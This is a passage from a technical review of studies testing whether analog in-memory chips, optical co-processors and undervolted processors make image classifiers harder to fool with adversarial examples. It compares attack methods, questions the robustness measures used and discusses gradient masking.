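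$$\text{NF} = \text{average of } \frac{I_{\text{ideal}} - I_{\text{actual}}}{I_{\text{ideal}}} .$$

The three crossbars had factors of 0.07, 0.14 and 0.26, meaning that their currents fell short of the ideal values by an average of 7, 14 and 26 percent. The first was a 64-by-64 array whose devices had a resistance of 300 kilohms in their most conductive state. The other two used 100-kilohm devices, the second in a 32-by-32 array and the third in a 64-by-64 array. The resistance of the surrounding circuit matters more when the array is larger or its devices are less resistive.

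The four scenarios covered white-box and black-box attackers, each with and without knowledge of the analog hardware. The black-box attackers either used the Square attack or trained three substitute networks on the target's raw label scores and attacked all three together, which Roy and colleagues call an ensemble attack. Attackers who didn't know about the hardware prepared their attacks entirely on an exact digital version of the network.

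The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 against these unaware attackers. The last column is for a digital network that rounds each input pixel to 4 bits, or 16 brightness levels.

| Attack | Exact digital | 7% crossbar | 14% crossbar | 26% crossbar | Digital, 4-bit input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 92.44% | 90.35% | 90.42% | 88.34% | 89.84% |
| White-box PGD, 1/255 | 19.64% | 17.56% | 46.12% | 54.98% | 55.29% |
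| White-box PGD, 2/255 | 0.51% | 0.45% | 8.51% | 17.22% | 14.94% |
| Ensemble, 4/255 | 18.91% | 17.15% | 26.60% | 30.35% | 31.89% |
| Square, 4/255 | 9.29% | 36.47% | 73.79% | 71.18% | 75.85% |

On the 26 percent crossbar, accuracy under the weaker PGD attack rose by 35 percentage points, while clean accuracy fell by 4 points. The attack caused the digital network to misclassify roughly 79 percent of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with only 38 percent for the crossbar. Doubling the maximum perturbation to 2/255 halved the gain. On the 7 percent crossbar, PGD transferred almost perfectly, and the hardware's errors only lowered accuracy.

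The Square attack lost the most effectiveness. It stops as soon as the digital copy gives a wrong answer, which probably leaves many images only just past the decision boundary, where a small shift in the scores is enough to restore the correct answer. Because the attack uses no gradients, Roy and colleagues concluded that the hardware protects the network by changing the inference itself as well as by hiding gradients.

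Results on the other datasets followed the same pattern, but with a larger loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 5.78 to 28.47 percent on the 26 percent crossbar, while clean accuracy fell from 71.42 to 55.48 percent. On ImageNet, the gain under attack was only 9.90 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Robustness Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), reported an ImageNet gain of 31.70 points, but it used top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five guesses.

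### Other mismatches do the same

Rounding the input to 4 bits protected the CIFAR-10 network about as well as the 26 percent crossbar did, and reduced clean accuracy less. Rounding removes most of the perturbation before it reaches the network. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced, they are 17 brightness steps apart, so changing a pixel by one step changes its rounded value only about one time in 17. The attacker in these tests did not know about the rounding, and one who did could design an attack that accounts for it.

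Roy and colleagues concede that other defences protected better, but argue that the crossbar has the advantage of needing no extra computation. That is a fair point against elaborate defences, but a much weaker one against rounding, which needs almost no computation. Roy and colleagues also tested a defence that randomly sets signals inside the network to zero. It kept 64.26 percent accuracy under PGD at 1/255 but lowered clean accuracy to 79.76 percent.

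Digital circuits that multiply inexactly to save energy can also disrupt transferred attacks. In *Defending with Errors* (2022), FGSM images of handwritten digits fooled an exact network every time but fooled the same network with approximate arithmetic only 12 percent of the time. However, the mismatch between the two networks is unplanned, so it can also shift scores in the attacker's favour. Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, found attacks that reduced an approximate network's accuracy by up to 53 percent while hardly affecting the exact one.

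### When the attacker uses the analog network

Roy and colleagues then let the attackers use a simulated crossbar. The white-box attacker ran the network forward on it, and the ensemble attacker trained the substitute networks on the crossbar's outputs. The table shows accuracy on the 26 percent crossbar when the attacker's crossbar matches the target.

| Dataset and attack | Exact digital target | Crossbar, unaware attacker | Crossbar, matching attacker |
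|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble at 4/255 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD at 1/255 | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% |
| CIFAR-100, ensemble at 4/255 | 9.88% | 12.59% | 2.17% |
| ImageNet, PGD at 1/255 | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% |

On CIFAR-10, the matching white-box attacker removed about three quarters of the gain at 1/255 and more than nine tenths at 2/255. On ImageNet, it removed almost all of the gain.

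This is expected if the protection comes from mismatch. Once trained, the crossbar model is deterministic, so the same image and weights always produce the same output. The simulated network is a different fixed network from the one the unaware attacker studied. The attacker has no noise to average out and needs only to attack the simulated network.

Attacks were also weak when the attacker used a different crossbar from the target's. Images prepared on the 26 percent crossbar left the 7 percent crossbar with 43.45 percent accuracy at 1/255, compared with 17.56 percent for images prepared on exact hardware. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.60 percent, which is the ImageNet result.) The 7 percent crossbar behaves more like exact arithmetic than like the 26 percent crossbar, so an attacker targeting it would have done better to prepare the images on exact hardware.

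Roy and colleagues suggest that attackers will struggle to get the right model, because the errors arise deep inside the chip and manufacturers may not disclose the technology. The ensemble attack weakens that argument, since it needs only the scores that the analog network returns for the attacker's queries. It reduced accuracy to 1.27 percent, compared with 18.91 percent for the digital network when the attacker queried that network instead.

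Some of the drop may have occurred because substitute networks trained on analog outputs were better for preparing attacks, and not because the attacker knew more about the hardware. On CIFAR-10, the same attack cut accuracy on the 7 percent crossbar from 17.15 to 1.95 percent, even though the attacker had queried the 26 percent crossbar. On CIFAR-100, however, accuracy on the 7 percent crossbar hardly changed, while accuracy on the matching crossbar fell sharply. On both datasets, keeping the circuit secret did not protect the network that the attacker had queried.

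The results for the adaptive Square attack are harder to interpret. Roy and colleagues allowed 30 queries instead of 1,000 because simulating the crossbar was slow, and they raised the perturbation budget to 8/255. The digital network kept 67.5 percent accuracy and the matching 14 percent crossbar kept 66.6 percent. The attack was weak against both with so few queries, but the crossbar showed no advantage.

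Against the matching white-box attacker, the crossbar still kept 9 points of its CIFAR-10 gain at 1/255. That remainder may reflect a weakness in the attack, which calculated gradients as if the multiplication were exact because a real chip cannot run backwards. But the simulated crossbar is a small neural network, so an attacker could differentiate it and handle the converters' rounding with the same shortcut as in noisy training. Roy and colleagues did not try this stronger attack, so 28.84 percent is an upper limit on the crossbar's accuracy against a well-informed attacker.

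### A measure that rewards lower clean accuracy

In *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) reported a benefit even when the attacker used the analog network. They simulated crossbars of three sizes, with wire resistance and random fixed differences between devices, running VGG8 on CIFAR-10 and the larger VGG16 on CIFAR-100. They treated a smaller "adversarial loss", which is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, as greater robustness. The crossbars' loss was smaller than that of exact digital hardware by more than 10 to 20 percentage points.

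Adversarial loss, the drop in accuracy under attack, also shrinks when clean accuracy falls, so a smaller loss doesn't always mean a more robust network. A network that guessed at random would have a loss of zero. Suppose an attack takes a digital network from 90 to 10 percent accuracy and an analog network from 70 to 10 percent. The analog network's loss is 60 points and the digital network's is 80, yet the analog network classifies no more of the attacked images correctly, and its accuracy on clean images is 20 points lower.

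Adversarial loss, the drop in accuracy under attack, can make a less accurate network look more robust, as in the results of Roy and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble attack reduced the digital network's accuracy from 71.42 to 9.88 percent, a loss of 61.54 points. The matching attack reduced the 26 percent crossbar's accuracy from 55.48 to 2.17 percent, a loss of 53.31 points. The crossbar was less accurate on both clean and attacked images, but its adversarial loss was about 8 points smaller.

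Attack success rate avoids most of this problem because it counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. In the invented example, the rate is 89 percent for the digital network and 86 percent for the analog one.

Bhattacharjee and Panda warn that their noise-trained network appears more robust than their ordinary one only because its clean accuracy is much lower. The same warning applies to their main comparison between analog and digital hardware, because clean accuracy fell on every crossbar and fell most on the largest, which they describe as the most robust. They show clean accuracies only as bar charts, so readers cannot work out precisely how much of the improvement in robustness is real.

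Adversarial loss is least informative under strong attacks. When an attack reduces accuracy to zero, the loss equals clean accuracy, so comparing two such losses only compares clean accuracies. The noise-trained VGG8 may have been close to zero accuracy under attack on digital hardware, since its loss under PGD rose only from 81.25 points at a budget of 2/255 to 84.16 points at 32/255.

The choice of measure may also explain why Bhattacharjee and Panda found that crossbars outperformed 4-bit input rounding by 12 to 15 points, while Roy and colleagues found the two about equal. Bhattacharjee and Panda compared the two methods on CIFAR-100, where their crossbars lost more clean accuracy than on CIFAR-10.

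Another of their tests supports the view that mismatch matters more than randomness. Increasing the random variation between devices from 5 to 15 percent brought no further benefit, but lowering the devices' minimum resistance, which makes the systematic circuit errors larger, reduced the adversarial loss.

### An attack that should have been stronger

In most of Bhattacharjee and Panda's tests, attacks computed on the analog network did less damage to it than attacks transferred from its digital copy. For the noise-trained VGG8 on 16-by-16 crossbars, PGD at 8/255 caused an adversarial loss of 73.11 points when transferred and 69.06 when computed on the crossbars. Both attacks had the same target, so clean accuracy cannot explain the difference.

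Bhattacharjee and Panda expected the result. They argue that the hardware's errors interfere with generating the attack and so obscure the gradient. But their calculation shows only that the analog network's gradient differs from the digital network's. That difference can make transferred images fail, but it should not hinder an attacker who uses the analog gradient. In their simulation, the circuit errors replace each table of conductances with a slightly different one. This produces an ordinary network with altered weights, and an attacker who knows those weights can compute its gradient exactly.

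An attacker with full access could also try the transferred image and submit whichever of the two worked, so full access should never be a disadvantage. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends checking that transferred attacks succeed less often than white-box ones. A white-box attack that does worse is usually flawed, often because of gradient masking. The guide also advises raising the budget until accuracy is no better than random guessing. Here, at a budget of 32/255, the transferred attack lowered the crossbar network's accuracy by 75.38 points and the on-hardware attack by only 70.46. So at least 4.9 percent of the images withstood the on-hardware attack but could have been misclassified under a better one.

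When Bhattacharjee and Panda halved the devices' minimum resistance, the on-hardware attack became the stronger one, lowering accuracy by 69.72 points compared with 61.61 for the transferred attack. They attribute the reversal to larger changes in the images. The on-hardware attack changed each pixel by 0.051 on average and the transferred one by 0.047, although both had the same limit of 8/255. If so, which attack looks stronger may depend on how much of the allowed change each one uses, and the earlier, weak on-hardware results are little guide to what a careful attacker could do.

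*Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda, 2021) is a follow-up that repeats the measure and the on-hardware results. It adds a digital source of error, memory cells that sometimes flip bits when the chip lowers their supply voltage to save energy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the layers and error rates that gave the highest accuracy under FGSM, then evaluated the chosen design with FGSM too. The attacker left the bit errors out of the gradient calculation, so this again tests whether attacks transfer from a network without the errors.

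### Combining analog errors with adversarial training

The networks attacked in the studies so far had no other defence, and without hardware errors their accuracy under attack soon fell to almost zero. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether analog errors still help a network trained on attacked images. They trained four residual networks with PGD images at budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 255, then ran them on the 14 and 26 percent crossbars.

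Adversarially trained networks tolerated the hardware less well than ordinary ones. On the 26 percent crossbar, they lost 10.3 points of clean accuracy on average, compared with 6.4 for ordinary networks. The largest loss was 20.12 points. In the later layers of the adversarially trained networks, the hardware's errors were larger relative to the signal, and the nonlinear functions between layers filtered out less of them. Tao and colleagues think that adversarial training puts the weights in sharp valleys of the loss, whereas noisy training favours wide ones.

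The table shows accuracy for one of the networks, a ten-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the result on exact digital hardware, then on the 26 percent crossbar. The attacker had the weights but did not know about the crossbar.

| Training images | No attack | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 89.85% → 86.51% | 1.02% → 6.53% | about 0% → about 0% |
| Attacked at 2/255 | 84.55% → 75.98% | 69.42% → 66.26% | 16.20% → 27.79% |
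| Attacked at 6/255 | 75.22% → 69.27% | 67.25% → 62.88% | 37.69% → 42.20% |

The crossbar improved accuracy only when the attack exceeded the budget used in training. Within that budget, the network resists most of the attack without the crossbar. On digital hardware, the network trained at 6/255 lost only 8 points of accuracy to an attack at 2/255, so there were few images the crossbar could correct, while the crossbar's errors lowered accuracy by nearly 6 points even without an attack. At 8/255, the attack lowered accuracy much more, and the crossbar restored some of the loss.

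Adversarial training contributed far more than the crossbar did. At 8/255, the ordinary network on the crossbar classified almost nothing correctly, while the network trained at 6/255 reached 37.69 percent accuracy on digital hardware. Tao and colleagues note that lighter adversarial training can sometimes give better accuracy on analog hardware, both with and without an attack. When the smaller of their CIFAR-100 networks was attacked with PGD at 2/255 on the 26 percent crossbar, it reached 37.06 percent after training at 2/255, compared with 29.46 percent after training at 6/255. But the lightly trained network did better still on digital hardware, at 42.52 percent. The finding is therefore useful to someone who has already decided to use an analog chip, but it is not a reason to choose one for security.

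Tao and colleagues also tested whether random noise could replace the crossbar. They measured how each layer's output on the crossbar differed from its digital output, then ran the network digitally with random noise that had the same mean and standard deviation as those differences. For networks trained at 2/255, the noise raised accuracy under attack by at most 4.85 points, compared with up to 11.59 points for the 26 percent crossbar. One likely reason is that independent random errors partly cancel when the next layer adds up its inputs, while the crossbar's errors follow a consistent pattern.

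An attacker could also learn that pattern. Tao and colleagues tested only attackers who assumed exact hardware, so the 11.59-point gain reflects how poorly attacks transfer to the crossbar. No one has tested how much of that gain adversarially trained networks would keep against an attack prepared on the crossbar itself.

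## Attacks on real noisy hardware

All the crossbar results above come from simulations. Lammie and colleagues at IBM Research in Zurich made the first attacks on a working analog in-memory chip (*Nature Communications*, February 2025). They found that the chip was harder to attack than digital versions of the same network, even for an attacker with full access to it. Other groups have tested defences that use optical hardware or processors running at low voltage, though several of these depend on secret weights or altered training rather than on noise during use.

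### One network on five platforms

IBM's HERMES chip has 64 cores and can store 4,194,304 weights. Each core holds a 256-by-256 array of weights, and each weight uses four phase-change devices, two for its positive part and two for its negative part. Lammie and colleagues used the chip to run a small residual network that classifies CIFAR-10 images. They trained the network normally, retrained it with simulated weight noise, and then compared five ways of running it.

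| Platform | Clean accuracy | Where the attack was prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, floating point | 88.42% | Same platform |
| Noise-trained network, floating point | 87.80% | Same platform |
| Noise-trained network, simulated digital accelerator | 86.56% | Same platform |
| Noise-trained network, simulated analog chip | 84.85% | Same platform |
| Noise-trained network, real analog chip | 84.31% | Simulated analog chip |

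The digital accelerator rounds weights to 4 bits and the signals between layers to 8 bits, and always gives the same output for the same input. The simulated analog chip adds random programming error, read noise and output noise at the levels Lammie and colleagues measured on the real chip.

In the main experiment, the attacker prepared images on the chip model and submitted them to the real chip. The attacker knew how noisy such chips are in general, but not the fixed errors of this particular one. This attacker therefore had more information than one working from an exact digital copy, but the attack still had to transfer from the model to the real chip.

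### How the attacks were scored

Lammie and colleagues used PGD and two gradient-free attacks, Square and OnePixel. For each attack they varied the number of steps and the size of the permitted change. They checked the attacked images by eye and kept the changes small enough that the images still matched their original labels. To compare platforms, they increased the number of steps and the permitted change together and plotted the attack success rate.

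To compute that rate, they ran each clean image and its attacked version on the same platform and left out images the network misclassified without an attack.

The attack success rate did not simply follow clean accuracy. As the floating-point network's accuracy rose from 64.46 to 88.39 percent during training, the success rate of one PGD attack stayed between 85.27 and 86.31 percent. It was noticeably lower, at 77.45 percent, only at the start of training, when the network was 21.98 percent accurate.

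Noise can still distort the measure, because the images that a noisy chip gets wrong are probably the ones that were easiest to attack. Suppose a digital network classifies 88 of 100 images correctly and an attack fools it on 44 of them, a success rate of 50 percent. If noise makes the chip misclassify four of those 44 before any attack, the attack fools it on 40 of the remaining 84, or 47.6 percent. The rate falls by 2.4 percentage points although no image has become harder to attack. Noise can also raise the rate, since fresh noise alone can cause an error on an image's second run, which then counts as a successful attack.

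The five platforms ranked in the same order of robustness under all three attacks. The original network was the easiest to attack, followed by the noise-trained network in floating point, the digital accelerator and the analog chip. The chip model's results closely matched those of the real chip. Lammie and colleagues plot the success rates but give no table of values, so the size of each gain is hard to state precisely.

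Comparing the first two platforms provides a test that Mehonic's simulations of stuck devices lacked. Both platforms run on exact hardware, and the attacker uses each network's own gradients, so the difference between them can't come from hardware noise or from a mismatch between the gradients and the network under attack. The second network, which was trained with noise, was somewhat harder to attack. The Square and OnePixel attacks agreed with PGD, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation. However, the second network also had an extra round of training, and a fair control would have given the first network the same extra training without noise.

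### Which noise protects

To find the source of the protection, Lammie and colleagues altered the chip model to have only one kind of random noise at a time. They tested fixed and fresh noise, each on either the weights or the array outputs.

More noise of any kind weakens attacks and lowers clean accuracy, so the kinds were compared at sizes that each reduced the network's clean accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points. Fixed and fresh noise reached that loss at nearly the same size. On the weights, the standard deviations were 0.123 for fixed noise and 0.125 for fresh noise. At the output, they were 0.389 and 0.410. Accuracy varied more between runs with fixed noise, as one would expect, because a single draw then affects every test image.

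At equal accuracy loss, output noise protected the network better against PGD than weight noise, whether the noise was fixed or fresh. Output noise also did better against Square and OnePixel, which Lammie and colleagues tested with fresh noise only. The real chip has both weight and output noise, and its robustness fell between that of the two noise types alone. When they mixed the two in different proportions, keeping the accuracy loss at about 5 points, the attack success rate rose roughly in line with the share of weight noise.

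Lammie and colleagues conclude that the size of the noise and whether it depends on the input both matter, but that its location hardly does. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of input-dependence and location, because all the weight noise grew with the input and all the output noise had a constant size. Adding output noise with a standard deviation of s‖x‖, which grows with the input as weight noise does, could separate them. If this noise protected as poorly as weight noise, input-dependence would be the cause.

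The finding about fixed noise is harder to interpret. Fixed noise should not stop an attacker who has the altered network's gradients. The interpretation depends on whether the simulation kept the same fixed errors between preparing an attack and evaluating it, which the preprint does not specify.

If the simulation drew new errors for the evaluation, the attacker was effectively preparing images on one chip and submitting them to another. Fixed noise would then protect the network because the two chips' errors differ, and it would be unsurprising that it did as well as fresh noise. If the simulation kept the same errors, fixed noise protected the network even though the attacker was using its exact weights, which would suggest that the attack was weak. Neither case is evidence that fixed errors protect a chip from an attacker who has measured them.

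In the ablation, Lammie and colleagues matched the real chip's resistance with weight noise alone only when the noise lowered accuracy by the full 5 points. Noise that lowered accuracy by 1 or 2.5 points still helped, but much less. Rounding and other deterministic effects contributed almost nothing.

### Attacking with the chip in the loop

A hardware-in-the-loop attacker uses the real chip to prepare the images. The chip cannot run backward to supply the gradient that PGD needs, and the intended weights differ from the programmed ones. Lammie and colleagues got around this as follows:

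1. Send about 2,000 random input vectors through each crossbar and record the outputs.
2. Find the weights that best explain those measurements.
3. Run the current version of the attacked image through the chip, recording the input to every layer and the final label scores.
4. Build a copy of the network in software, put the estimated weights and recorded signals into it, and calculate the gradient backward through the copy.
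5. Change the image by one PGD step and return to step 3.

Step 2 solves

$$\hat G = \underset{G}{\operatorname{argmin}}\sum_{b=1}^{2000}\lVert G x_b - \tilde y_b\rVert_2 ,$$

where x_b is an input vector and ỹ_b is the noisy output that the chip returned for it. This is essentially a least-squares fit. Each column of a full crossbar has 256 unknown weights, so 2,000 products give nearly eight measurements for every unknown. With independent noise and inputs of standard deviation 1, an ordinary least-squares fit would leave an error in each weight of only about a fortieth of the noise in a single output. Slow fluctuations would not average out so well, and drift gradually makes the estimate out of date, so the attacker may have to repeat the measurements.

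OnePixel needs only the label scores, so its hardware-in-the-loop version skips the estimation and queries the chip directly. Both attacks are slow because each step depends on the previous result, so the attacker cannot run many steps at once to keep all the cores busy. Lammie and colleagues therefore used 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, instead of the full 10,000. They alternated attacked images with clean ones so that drift would affect both equally.

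The attacks prepared on the real chip fooled it more often than those prepared on the chip model. The main difference is that the attacker with the real chip had measured its fixed errors, so some of the protection in the main experiment probably came from the attacker not knowing them. This agrees with the crossbar simulations, where attacks improved sharply once the attacker could use the analog network.

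Even so, the hardware-in-the-loop attacks succeeded less often than attacks prepared and evaluated on the digital accelerator. This is the best evidence so far that a real analog chip keeps some protection against an attacker with physical access to it. The lower success rate could mean that fresh noise makes the chip harder to attack, or that the attack was weaker than it could have been.

The attack may be weaker on the chip than it could be. The attacker gets the same signals from every run of the digital accelerator, but on the chip the signals from step 3 come from a single noisy run, even though the weights in the software copy are averages over many measurements. In their preprint, Lammie and colleagues do not describe averaging gradients over repeated runs, which is the standard way to attack a random model. OnePixel has a similar weakness because it keeps whichever pixel change appears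 to work best, and on noisy hardware a change can look good by chance in a single run. Running each candidate several times would reduce that problem.

Lammie and colleagues argue that such attacks are impractical because the attacker needs access to signals inside the chip, or a side channel that reveals them, and because the resulting images are tailored to one chip and so are ill-suited to attacking thousands of devices. The first point is reasonable for a sealed product. The second is weaker, because anyone attacking many chips could prepare images on the chip model. Those images also fooled the real chip, though less often, and making them required no access to it.

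### Larger networks and older chips

The remaining experiments are simulations with the chip model. RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, is roughly 30 times too large for the chip. Lammie and colleagues tested it on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa's accuracy was 86.20 percent in floating point, 85.72 after noisy training, 82.69 on the digital accelerator and 81.96 on the chip model.

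They attacked it with a gradient-based method that replaces words while trying to keep the meaning, and the chip model again resisted best. But text attacks are hard to score because the original label may no longer apply to the altered sentence, so some of the "successful" attacks may not be real mistakes. One attacked sentence, originally about a statue of John Knox outside a cathedral, began "OutsideBeyond streets landmark will find found some monument John Sir", yet it scored 0.91 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity.

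The pattern also held on a harder image task, in which a larger network identifies 10,000 species of plants and animals. Clean accuracy was 60.09 percent in floating point and 57.66 percent on the chip model, but the chip model resisted all three image attacks best.

As the simulated chip aged, drift caused larger errors, which again tended to make it harder to attack but reduced its accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.06 percent just after programming to 83.71 percent after a day and 80.87 percent after a week. Most of the change in robustness came on the first day.

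### What the chip's users gain

The analog chip can have a lower attack success rate than the digital accelerator and still give fewer correct answers under attack, because it is less accurate to begin with. Without an attack, the digital accelerator classifies 86.56 percent of images correctly. If an attack succeeds on 60 percent of those, accuracy falls to about 34.6 percent. The chip starts from 84.31 percent, so it does better only if the attack succeeds less than 58.9 percent of the time. That is a reduction of only about one percentage point, but most images in ordinary use are not attacked, and on those the chip makes about 2.3 more mistakes per hundred.

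The benefit therefore depends on how often attacks happen. If the chip got ten more of every hundred attacked images right (a hypothetical figure), it would make fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 18 percent of all images were attacked.

Lammie and colleagues argue that an analog chip protects against attacks with no further loss of accuracy for someone who buys it to save energy, since that buyer has already accepted the loss. They acknowledge that dedicated defences may protect better. They also expect the protection to shrink as engineers build more precise chips, and suggest that designers could deliberately keep or add some noise at the outputs. That would mean giving up accuracy for the sake of protection, and a digital chip could add random noise too.

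The choice of baseline also limits the comparison. The accelerator's 4-bit weights and 8-bit signals sensibly match the precision of an analog chip, but other digital designs are possible. A more useful comparison would add random noise to the digital network, equal in size to the chip's noise. If the two then resisted attacks equally well, noise would explain the result and analog hardware would have no special advantage.

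### An optical layer with secret weights

A French company, LightOn, built a co-processor that multiplies by shining light through a material that scatters it. The input x sets a pattern of light, the material mixes it at random, and a camera records the brightness of the result:

$$y = |Ux|^2 .$$

U is a large matrix of complex random numbers, set by the material and the same in every run. Nobody knows its entries, not even the owner. It is like the fixed errors in crossbars, except that its entries have no intended values. *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues, 2021) puts this layer near the end of an image classifier. The defence relies on keeping U secret, not on random noise in the device.

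Nobody can calculate a gradient through an unknown matrix, so Cappelli and colleagues train the layers before it with direct feedback alignment, which sends those layers a random projection of the error at the output. Their white-box attackers had to use the same method or substitute a different random matrix for U.

The white-box tests used the real optical co-processor. Accuracy under PGD was 20 to 40 percentage points higher than for an ordinary network, with no loss of clean accuracy. Robustness also improved when the real device was tested on adversarial images prepared on a separate ordinary network. But this second improvement was due to the training method, since a network trained the same way without the optical layer resisted the transferred images even better.

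The black-box results come from a simulated co-processor. With 15,000 queries, the strongest attack fooled the ordinary network on every CIFAR-10 image it had originally classified correctly. With the defence, the attack's success rate was 70 percent. Much of the gain came from converting the signals to zeros and ones before they enter the optical layer, a step that needs no optics. The random matrix also helped, but an ordinary computer could apply one too.

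Optics matter mainly for keeping the matrix U secret from someone who has broken into the host computer. An intruder who can use the device freely can still estimate U from its outputs. For a matrix with 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, Cappelli and colleagues put the time needed at 72 minutes for a relative error of 32 percent and 19 hours for 8 percent. The owner could change the matrix before the intruder finishes, for instance by changing the wavelength of the light, and retrain the final part of the network.

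However, the white-box experiments used a matrix with only 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. By Cappelli and colleagues' scaling rule, an intruder would need roughly 12 seconds to estimate it with 32 percent error, and about three minutes for 8 percent. Real overheads would add to these times, but the matrix would not stay secret for long.

Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) addressed this attacker in a follow-up, *ROPUST*. They acknowledge that hiding the parameters "falls short of adversarial training" on its own, so they added the optical layer to nine networks that already had adversarial training. All nine became more robust to a standard set of attacks. In simulation, removing either the secrecy or the unusual training method took away much of the benefit. Against the Square attack, though, retraining an ordinary final layer without any optics gave the same improvement.

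They then gave the attacker partial knowledge of U. Even rough knowledge could break the defence if it was accurate in the right way, and the attack's success rose abruptly once that accuracy passed a threshold. They argue that real estimation methods stay below this threshold because those methods reproduce the device's outputs without recovering U.

That argument may not hold against a better attack. Multiplying a row of U by a complex number of length 1 changes the row's entries but leaves the output |Ux|² the same for every x, so the gradients are also the same. An attacker who reproduces the outputs well enough could differentiate the whole estimated layer, whereas the attacker in *ROPUST* used the estimate only in place of U in the backward calculation.

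### Processors run below their rated voltage

Digital chips can also produce errors when their supply voltage is lowered. This saves energy but slows the transistors, and below some voltage signals arrive too late and bits come out wrong. Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues (2021), in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, proposed running image classifiers at such low voltages. The errors might restore the correct label of an adversarial image. Alternatively, the system can run each image twice, at normal and at low voltage, and flag it as suspicious if the answers differ.

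They tried this on a programmable chip, but the software controlling it often crashed between 0.660 and 0.648 volts because the processor running that software shared a power supply with the classifier. So they inserted random bit flips instead, and tested the defence in a software simulation that they had checked against the chip. Across ten attacks, the simulated system detected an average of 90 percent of attacked images for a network trained on ImageNet and 77 percent for one trained on CIFAR-10. It restored the correct label for roughly half.

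The results behind those averages vary widely. In one ImageNet setting, the system corrected between 49 and 66 percent of images from the more elaborate attacks, but only 10 percent of those from FGSM. It also raised false alarms on about 10 percent of unchanged images because its two runs gave different answers.

Majumdar and colleagues measured energy on the physical chip. Correction used about 30 percent less energy than normal operation, while detection, which includes a second run, used about 70 percent more.

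Undervolting errors vary randomly from chip to chip but tend to recur in the same places on a given chip, so they behave much like fixed errors. Majumdar and colleagues tested two attackers who knew about the defence. One prepared images using a network with random errors, and the other had full use of a different device. At the lowest error rate, the system detected 88 percent of the first attacker's images and 81 percent of the second's. Both tests used simulated devices, and neither attacker knew the errors of the device under attack. An attacker who had measured those errors could build them into the attack, as the IBM team did with its chip's programming errors.

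In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) lowered the voltage of a real graphics processor during training only. The finished network runs at normal voltage and always gives the same output for a given input, so an attacker faces no noise. They trained three small image classifiers and attacked each with 100 steps of PGD, using its own gradients. The networks trained at low voltage kept higher accuracy under attack, with and without adversarial training. The gain was smallest for the largest network.

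This test is fairer than most because it doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. It is unclear, though, why such tiny errors would have any effect. Omidi and colleagues found nearly all the flipped bits in the part of a number that holds its finer digits, and running a finished network at low voltage hardly changed its accuracy. Tiny errors early in training can still grow until two runs end up with quite different weights, but changing the random seed can also produce quite different weights. Omidi and colleagues describe no repeated runs with different seeds, which would show how much robustness varies by chance. In their favour, robustness improved for every network and dataset they tried.

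### Flipped bits in a photonic processor

*The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) presents the imperfections of photonic processors as a built-in defence against adversarial attacks. In these attacks, the attacker flips bits in the memory that stores the network's weights, rather than changing the input.

In ordinary binary code, flipping the top bit moves a weight by half its range. With 4 bits, it turns −3 into 5. Lu and colleagues instead store the most sensitive weights in unary code, where the number of ones gives the value, so each flip changes the weight by only one step. Certain optical converters already use this code. A second mechanism detects groups of weights that an attacker has probably altered and replaces them with safer values. In an evaluation with up to 100 flipped bits, the two mechanisms together kept accuracy close to normal while using less than 3 percent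 more memory. Neither relies on random noise.

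## Attackers who average out the noise

Fresh noise makes each run of a network slightly different, but an attacker who can run the network many times can average the results and recover much of what the noise hides. The hardware-in-the-loop attack on IBM's chip may not have included this averaging. The history of software defences that add randomness on purpose is the best guide to what a stronger attack might do, and many of those defences failed once the attack took the randomness into account.

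### How gradients become useless

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can mask its gradients:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. A converter that rounds 0.37 to 0.4 also rounds 0.38 to 0.4, so its derivative is zero there, even though a larger change to the input would change the output. Numerical errors can have the same effect.
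- **Stochastic gradients** depend on random numbers drawn during the run, so the gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. Fresh device noise causes this kind of masking.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of calculation, for example when a defence cleans up an image in many small steps before classifying it. The product of 100 derivatives of 0.5 is less than 10⁻³⁰, and the product of 100 derivatives of 2 is more than 10³⁰.

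None of this removes the adversarial images. The attacker just needs another way to find them.

Attackers usually get around shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the image forward through the real defence but calculate the gradient backward through a smooth substitute. For rounding, the substitute can be a function that leaves its input unchanged, with a derivative of 1. Noisy training uses the same shortcut, and both Roy and colleagues and the IBM team used versions of it to attack analog networks. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack became much weaker or failed completely when they used the substitute in the forward pass too.

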